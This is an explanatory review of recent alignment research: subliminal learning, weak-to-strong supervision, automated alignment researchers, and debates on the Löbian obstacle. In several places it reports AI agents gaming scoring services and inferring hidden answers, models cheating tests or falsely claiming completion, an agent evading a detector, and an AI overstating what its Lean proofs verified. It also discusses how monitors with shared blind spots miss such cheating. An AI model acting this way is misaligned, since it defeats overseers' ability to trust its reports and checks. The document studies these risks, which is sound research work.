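*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction saying that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. The remaining replies are used to train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained student is sometimes much more likely than before to name the cat. Cloud and others described this effect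 in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) includes a control that helps show the trait comes from the teacher and not simply from training on numbers. A second student trains the same way on data from a copy of the model that had no special instruction.

The effect isn't limited to training data made of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight other kinds of task, though its strength varied. When the task was writing summaries, a liking for whales almost always passed to the student, but a liking for giraffes never did. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The meaning of the text apparently made little difference, since a teacher that liked dolphins raised the student's preference for them by 19.1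 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

A developer could test the student as well as read the data, but has to know what to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire both the teacher's traits and related ones, so testing only for the teacher's traits can miss part of the effect.

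### When the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile and results from a particular training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a number called the rank. Transmission was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and weaker at higher and lower ones. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect did not appear at all in Llama 3.1.

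The student also has to see similar surrounding text in training and in the test. Qwen, the main model used, normally receives a default system prompt, a short text before the conversation that tells the model what it is. An untrained copy named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. At rank 32, a student trained with the default prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test included that prompt, but in only 12.9% when the test left it out.

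This is reassuring for developers who train all of a model's weights, but less so for the many who use LoRA because it is cheap, or for customers who don't know how a company's training service works. Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI, whose models showed the effect reliably, doesn't publish the details of its service. The effect's dependence on the prompt is also only partly reassuring, because a test with the wrong prompt will find nothing.

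Teacher and student may not always need to share an origin, either. Most attempts to use numbers to transmit traits between different models have failed, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Aden-Ali and others in which ordinary language carried a trait from one architecture to another.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested what happens when each student model becomes the next teacher. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls, and only these first teachers trained on text about owls. Each copy wrote number sequences, a filter removed everything except digits and punctuation, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on what remained. That model then wrote the data for the next one, and the process continued for ten generations.

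The researchers asked every model to choose an animal and counted the replies that mentioned owls. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 replies, and the first teachers always mentioned them. The rate was 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. Between those generations, it fell by an average of only about a tenth of its previous value each time.

These figures describe three favourable cases. The researchers chose two of the three starting points because those teachers produced a lot of data that passed the filter. In a fourth line, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left very little to train on and the trait died out. Every generation also started from the same original model, whereas companies often start their next model from a new one.

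The researchers also measured the trait inside the network. Training the first teachers had shifted the network's internal numbers in a certain direction, so they checked how far each student had moved in that direction. To keep the measurement independent, they calculated the direction for each line from the teachers of the other two lines.

Without the default system prompt, tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the internal measure still showed a shift on every question. To check that this shift mattered, the researchers added the average shift of a tenth-generation student to the original model's internal numbers. The original model then began to mention owls, even without the default prompt.

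A gate that tested these students only without the prompt would have missed the trait, which was still there and returned with the prompt. The internal measure detected it, but only because the researchers had the original model for comparison and knew which trait to look for. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* suggests recording which model wrote the training data and testing that model directly. This is easier than finding a trace in the numbers, but it also works only for traits that somebody thinks to test.

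### A weak teacher and a strong student

The danger so far has been that a student model copies its teacher too faithfully. When the student is more capable than the teacher, copying the teacher's mistakes also wastes the student's ability. In 2023 Burns and others studied this problem as an analogy for a future in which people supervise systems smarter than themselves. They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and tested whether the strong model ended up better than its teacher.

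The usual measure is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25. A score of 0 means the student did no better than the teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

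In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, and both judged which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. Their best method scored 0.97, and their work cost about $18,000 in total.

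The agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, so they could tune against the test set. They kept lucky runs and in some cases used the scores to work out hidden answers. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. The result of 0.97 therefore probably overstates how good the method is. Better evidence is that the method also worked on separate maths and coding tasks, though another of the agents' methods worked on maths but failed on code.

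One method that scored 0.93 shows where the extra accuracy can come from. It uses a simple test: a judge who prefers reply A to reply B should still prefer A when B comes first. The method searches the strong model's internal numbers for a signal that passes this test, and gives more weight to the weak teacher's labels where they agree with the signal. Much of the standard therefore comes from the strong model's own consistency, and a model that was consistently wrong would also pass.

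The experiment caught such errors because the scoring service had the correct labels. No such service exists in the situation the research is meant to prepare for. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they succeeded on a problem whose results are easy to grade. They hope that a general solution would help with problems whose results are hard to grade, but the agents needed correct answers to find this solution.

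### Automated researchers and 28 people

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave similar agents a task closer to ordinary safety work. The study was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which is a stronger claim. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already introduced an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help.

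Chen and colleagues chose ten failures:

- agreeing with a user's false belief
- giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a stand-in for the real goal
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model from another developer. Every method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the agents could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

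The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed. A rise from 40% to 70% closed half the gap and counted as 0.5. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven results. For example, the ordinary average of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 is 0.57, but the geometric mean is 0.4. A method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, its maths or its ability to follow instructions.

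For each failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on one further benchmark, which was hidden from the agents. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always did better in Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods tuned on only one didn't generalise.

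For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the researchers.

Chen and colleagues say the contest was unequal. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. There were about four human ideas per failure, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the best of that many raises the result even if the methods are no better on average. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a second attempt might have changed that. The study therefore shows that agents which can test many ideas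 beat people who can test none. This may still be the relevant comparison for a company, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers received $150.

Starting the agents from the human ideas was a fairer test of judgement, and it made no clear difference to their results. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, giving each agent a different broad direction helped a great deal, because agents without one soon settled on the same few approaches. The two results are compatible if agents benefit from variety but not from these people's particular ideas.

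The outside checks in this study were fairly strong. Other groups had made the target models and the public benchmarks, and the agents had no access to the hidden test data. The supervision of the agents was less independent. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, read each method's code before it could run. Another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged. They found 39 cases (2.4%), mostly attempts to get a better score by resubmitting the same method, and none became a reported result. But the 2.4% includes only what these monitors recognised as cheating, so it would miss any kind that both agent and monitor fail to recognise.

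The choice of failures also favoured the agents, because people already know how to measure all ten. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concerns research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice, even when no agent intends harm. Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason to begin with measurable problems, so their results don't count against its argument.

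### What Anthropic tried on its own models

The experiments above mostly used small open models. Anthropic has also reported trying the same approach on its own models. These reports need separate treatment because outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) stated that leading AI models were already contributing to the development of their successors, and asked whether they could help as much with alignment. In the first attempt to move a result into production, Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' better weak-to-strong methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the range of chance.

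The method estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines that estimate with the strong model's own preference between the two replies. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the preferences badly, because they asked the model only for a single letter, A or B. They also observe that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents used to find them. High scores on small models poorly predicted results on large ones.

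The second attempt comes closest in these records to a model preparing a successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable on a general index (158 points to 156). The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of the training Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested.

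Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the model to a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Published training procedures for open models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more at this stage, so the result is impressive given how little data it used.

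This result is weaker evidence than the experiments on open models, where Petri was an independent test that played no part in choosing the methods. Here, Petri supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, and 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. The audit covers only the ten chosen failures, so two models with similar scores could still differ in other ways. For example, an unrelated trait that passed from one model to another through training data, like the liking for owls, would not affect the score. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that developers normally use to make a model more capable.

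People chose the ten failures, the audit and the grounds for rejection. Sonnet 5 searched for training data that met their standard, but it did not decide whether the new model was good enough. This division of work avoids the Löbian obstacle because Sonnet 5 did not have to trust the new model's reasoning.

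## What follows for using AI to align stronger AI

The division of work in Anthropic's experiment will become harder to maintain as models improve, because people will have more output to judge and will understand less of it. A common plan is to have AI systems do part of the judging too, so that each generation helps decide whether the next is safe to use.

Arguments about this plan often conflate three demands: that a model prove its successor sound, that people's confidence in the successor be accurate, and that some evidence come from outside the series of models. Löb's theorem applies directly only to the demand for proof.

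### A person, a model and its successor

Suppose a person and a model both review 1,000 candidates to replace the model, 200 of which have a serious flaw. Each reviewer misses 10% of the flaws, and neither rejects a sound candidate.

The person misses 20 flawed candidates. If the model's misses are independent of the person's, it misses two of those 20, or 1% of all the flaws. If the model and the person miss the same flaws, all 20 get through and the model's review adds nothing. A third option is to replace the model with a weaker checker that misses 30% of flaws, independently of the person.

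| Second reviewer | Flaws that both miss | Flawed candidates among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Model, independent misses | 1% | 2 of 802 (0.25%) |
| Model, same misses as the person | 10% | 20 of 820 (2.4%) |
| Weaker checker, independent misses | 3% | 6 of 806 (0.7%) |

The weaker checker is more useful than a model that misses the same errors as the person. Adding ten more copies of that model wouldn't help, since they would all miss the same 10%.

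None of these figures would satisfy someone who demands a proof of soundness. They would ask the model to prove, before the successor runs, that whatever the successor concludes will be true, and this demand runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Calibrated trust requires only that the reported risk be accurate. If the reviewers report a 0.25% risk but miss the same flaws, they understate the risk about tenfold. Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from reporting 2.4%, but they need to know how much their mistakes overlap. To measure this, people could plant 1,000 known flaws and count how many both reviewers miss. The count would be about 10 if their misses are independent and 100 if they are identical. However, people can plant only flaws they have thought of, and the overlap may be greater for flaws they haven't thought of.

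Evidence from outside the chain means a check whose mistakes don't come from the model or its ancestors. It could be an experiment with a known answer, an unrelated model or a person who hasn't relied on the model's explanations. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a check. A proof by the model wouldn't replace the check, because the proof might use the wrong definition of "safe".

### Billions of rewrites

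Benja Fallenstein defends the demand for proof in Muehlhauser's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), though she doesn't expect a realistic AI to prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. She thinks a self-improving AI may rewrite itself billions of times, and its goals have to survive every rewrite. She says a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success, since a billion such risks add up to at most 1%.

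Tests can't establish a failure rate that low, since it would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it. They also can't establish what Fallenstein wants to know, which is whether an early rewrite will still have the intended results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having those resources. That leaves abstract reasoning, and the only way she knows to become confident enough in it is formally verified proof. The proofs would cover how the program behaves on an ideal computer, and probabilistic reasoning would deal with faults in real ones.

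Her interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, raised an alternative from Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. Steinhardt would start with martingales, a tool from probability theory that can limit the total risk over a very long series of uncertain steps. Suppose a danger score starts at 1, never goes below 0, and means disaster if it reaches 100. If no update raises the score's expected value, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many updates there are. Single updates can still be risky. For example, each update might double the score or permanently reduce it to 0, with equal probability. The score then needs seven doublings in a row to pass 100, which has a probability of 1 in 128.

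Fallenstein replied that this sometimes allows somewhat larger risks, but still requires extremely high confidence in most of the rewrites. Calculations with the danger score support her point. If each update raises the score's expected value by just one part in 100 million, the limit on the risk grows about 22,000-fold over a billion updates and becomes useless. But if the updates tend to lower the score by more than the error in estimating their effect, the 1% limit holds. A process that keeps repairing itself therefore needs much less precision than one designed only to avoid damage.

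Steinhardt and Fallenstein continued the argument after September 2013, in the comments on Muehlhauser's post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt thought Löb's theorem was a strange place to start, because people predict their own behaviour fairly well and their reasoning seems nowhere near the limits that Gödel and Löb found. Programmers also prove useful facts about software all the time, although no method works for every program. An AI that rewrites itself could choose to consider only rewrites that are easy to analyse. For example, it could sort all possible situations into a finite number of groups, work out which groups can lead to which others, and check every path.

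Fallenstein answered that the problem lies in a chain of AIs, each building the next, rather than in analysing a given program. Nobody at the start can analyse the millionth AI's design, because a much more intelligent system will have built it on principles that nobody yet knows. The argument for its safety must therefore be the general one that each system builds only safe successors, which themselves build only safe successors. This requires each system to reason that the next one will reason correctly, and Löb's theorem blocks that step.

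She also proposed a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping his values. She expected that it would either fail or realise how much confidence each change requires and give up on making so many. She would have thought the obstacle mattered less if someone had made a convincing case that the emulation could succeed by ordinary reasoning. Steinhardt said he expected that some form of reasoning more like human thought than like logic would still be safe enough. Neither of them had evidence that could settle the question.

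Another participant asked why an AI would need billions of successive modifications when people don't. Much of the argument depends on the answer. With 20 generations of models instead of a billion rewrites, each generation has to be about 99.95% reliable for the same 99% chance of success. That is demanding, but methods other than proof could conceivably achieve it. Training makes a huge number of small changes to a network's weights, but developers test the result rather than approve each change separately.

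Fallenstein's position requires a proof of soundness, and Löb's theorem fully applies to it. Steinhardt asks for a reliable limit on the probability of failure, a form of calibrated trust, and he considers the theorem a distraction.

Paul Christiano took a position between them in the same discussion. He agreed that Muehlhauser had oversold his result on probabilistic reflection, but said that nobody had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He said such reasoning was worth understanding even if people manage it without a theory. Logical induction, published three years later, supplied part of such a framework with its self-trust theorem.

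In the interview, Fallenstein had also doubted that using probabilities would solve the problem, because self-referring sentences cause trouble for simple forms of probabilistic reasoning too. She was right about exact self-knowledge, but in 2013 it wasn't yet clear how much self-trust a small margin of error would allow.

### Keeping the training procedure fixed

Developers could try to avoid the chain of rewrites by never letting an AI change the procedure that trains it, as the reader of *Seeking Collaborators* had suggested to Demski. The network doesn't decide whether its weights change, so if people can establish once that the procedure is trustworthy, no model has to judge its successor, and full self-reference doesn't arise.

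Demski worried that training might produce inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. A network trained on long tasks may learn to make plans, and some of those plans could be about the network itself. If it also works on its developer's software, it may be able to edit the training program. The program then stays fixed only as long as the network can't change it or doesn't try to.

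He added that knowing what the training would eventually converge to isn't enough, because any interesting learning system takes too long to get there. The guarantees for logical inductors have the same weakness.

The reader replied that a good heuristic guarantee for the whole system would have to show that any inner agents were too limited and contained to improve themselves. This is a fair answer, but we don't have such a guarantee. The reader was also pessimistic about getting one, and doubted that people could work out within two decades how to train inner agents to have the right goals.

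The fixed-procedure argument is strongest when separate hardware or software enforces the fixed part, as with the filter that blocks commands above 12 volts. It is weaker when the boundary is unclear. For example, one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got around a detector whose code it couldn't see. A model that can only write training data can still pass on unintended traits, as in the owl experiments.

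This position requires people to have reasons for trusting the procedure that don't come from the models it produces. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, since no model has to prove anything about a successor. If an inner agent insisted on such proofs before improving itself, the theorem would be an obstacle for that agent but not for the developers.

### One inductor for people and one for AI

Demski has put aside his attempts to perfect decision theory in favour of a model closer to what happens at leading AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and another represents the progress of AI. He asks when the first should trust the second. He wants researchers to state their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion. He doesn't ask for a proof of absolute safety from no assumptions, which he considers impossible.

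The self-trust theorem suggests that such trust could mean the human inductor gives A a probability of at least about 0.9 after learning that the AI's credence in A was above 0.9. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the credence comes from a different inductor.

The human inductor might learn to defer to the AI the same way it learns other things. Suppose it can see the AI's credences, and they are better than its own prices at predicting which statements will turn out to be theorems. A trader who copies the AI would then make money until the human's prices caught up. But this works only if questions keep getting settled. An AI could be right about every question that people can eventually settle and wrong about whether its successor is safe, and traders could not profit from that error.

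Demski has a related concern that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often on purpose. An AI system, unlike a bridge, might behave differently because engineers are relying on its record.

Demski describes the state of this work in *What comes with cheap math*. His criterion for trustworthiness comes from *Deference Done Better*, whose results he has been adapting to logical inductors. He and his collaborator Anson Berns then examined whether particular constructions meet the criterion. Berns concentrated on negative results and Demski on positive ones. Demski lists several limitations. The model covers how to give an AI the right objective, but not whether a trained system would pursue it. It also leaves out updateless decision theory and self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if an AI forecasts that a project will fail and people abandon it as a result, the forecast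 comes true, but an optimistic forecast might also have come true.

The research was itself a small case of the problem it studied. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics and checked it in Lean. At the time of writing, Demski hadn't read the Lean proofs or the formal theorem statements. He studied ordinary written proofs and asked the AI whether the Lean versions established the same claims. Several times this revealed large gaps between what the AI had claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expects there are more. He planned to rewrite the results himself before publishing them properly. Demski points out that Lean can't check whether a model of the world is a good one, and that it is easy to make a theorem provable by adding assumptions.

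In the two-inductor model, trust has to be calibrated and supported by an argument for when it is justified. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent such trust, because neither inductor has to prove that the other is sound.

### Automating alignment research

Joe Carlsmith makes a long and fairly hopeful case for handing alignment research to AI in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take an enormous amount of work, and human researchers are few and slow. If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, those people will probably run out of time.

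Carlsmith's first target is what Jan Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also do it by building an alignment MVP first, and would probably get there faster. They could still evaluate the research as it appears and step in when they find a problem.

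Carlsmith's main concern is how to tell good research from bad. Some research only has to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Other research resembles ordinary science or mathematics, where people can run an experiment or check a proof. To judge conceptual research, people can do little except think about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record on such questions much weaker.

He proposes automating the empirical and formal work first, then using it to get better at evaluating conceptual work. For example, AI researchers could run many experiments on how models generalise from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't. The plan could fail if the models are scheming, meaning that they secretly pursue their own goals, because they might then sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. It could also fail for lack of time, data or money.

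This position requires calibrated trust, backed as far as possible by experiments and proofs that people can check independently. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out either.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that serious problems are likely even without scheming. In the plan it describes, each round of research ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. This estimate could go wrong in two ways.

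One risk is that individual results are wrong and nobody notices. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people are least likely to catch. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for cruder failures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as the tasks become harder to check.

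The other is that each result is sound on its own, but people combine them badly. Suppose ten studies each give a model a 90% chance of being safe, and the remaining doubt in each comes from the same assumption, that the model can't tell when it is being tested. If that assumption is false, all ten studies fail, so there is a 10% chance that none of them supports the conclusion. Someone who treated the studies as independent would put that chance at one in ten billion. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect more overlap between agents with the same weights and training data.

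In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists believed that an invisible medium carried light until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an optimistic assessment if it leads a company to deploy a dangerous model.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds a commercial reason to expect this failure. As computing power grows, AI checking becomes cheaper than paying people to check, so firms have an incentive to switch. The paper's mathematical model multiplies the rate at which alignment deteriorates by a factor much larger than 1, to represent errors shared by the AI and its checker. The cost argument is plausible, but the paper assumes the size of the factor rather than measuring it. Researchers could begin to estimate it using planted flaws.

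On the optimistic side, *Alignment is not solved* suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the results, and replicating the most interesting ones many times. It also argues, convincingly, that people could get much more done if models handled all the engineering, even if nobody manages to automate judgement about which research is worth doing. Replication catches lucky runs and programming mistakes, but not an assumption that every replication shares, so it would be more valuable if an unrelated model did it using a different method.

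A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggested that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can measure progress in capabilities objectively, by revenue and electricity production, and can recover from failures and try again. People have only their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. If this difference is inherent to the problems, extra effort won't remove it.

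Chen and colleagues similarly worry that their automated researchers have nothing to improve against when there is no benchmark. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so observing them reliably is expensive. Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast rare failures and the results of expensive experiments. These forecasters could supply some of the missing feedback, but they would have to learn mostly from failures people already know about. A fair test would be to leave whole types of failure out of the training data and check whether the forecasters still predict them.

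Bowkis and colleagues add a requirement that closely resembles the Löbian obstacle. If the next model will also do alignment research, its safety assessment has to estimate whether people will be able to evaluate that research well enough to judge the model that follows. Trust in one generation therefore depends partly on trust in later assessments, as in Fallenstein's chain of a million systems. An agent that demanded proof could not approve even the first successor, whereas a person who thinks in probabilities can simply assign 99% confidence.

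The 99% is hard to justify because nobody has a track record with models that don't exist yet. This difficulty doesn't come from Löb's theorem. People would have the same trouble using one company's model to assess a rival's next model, built with entirely different methods, even though no system would be assessing its own way of reasoning.
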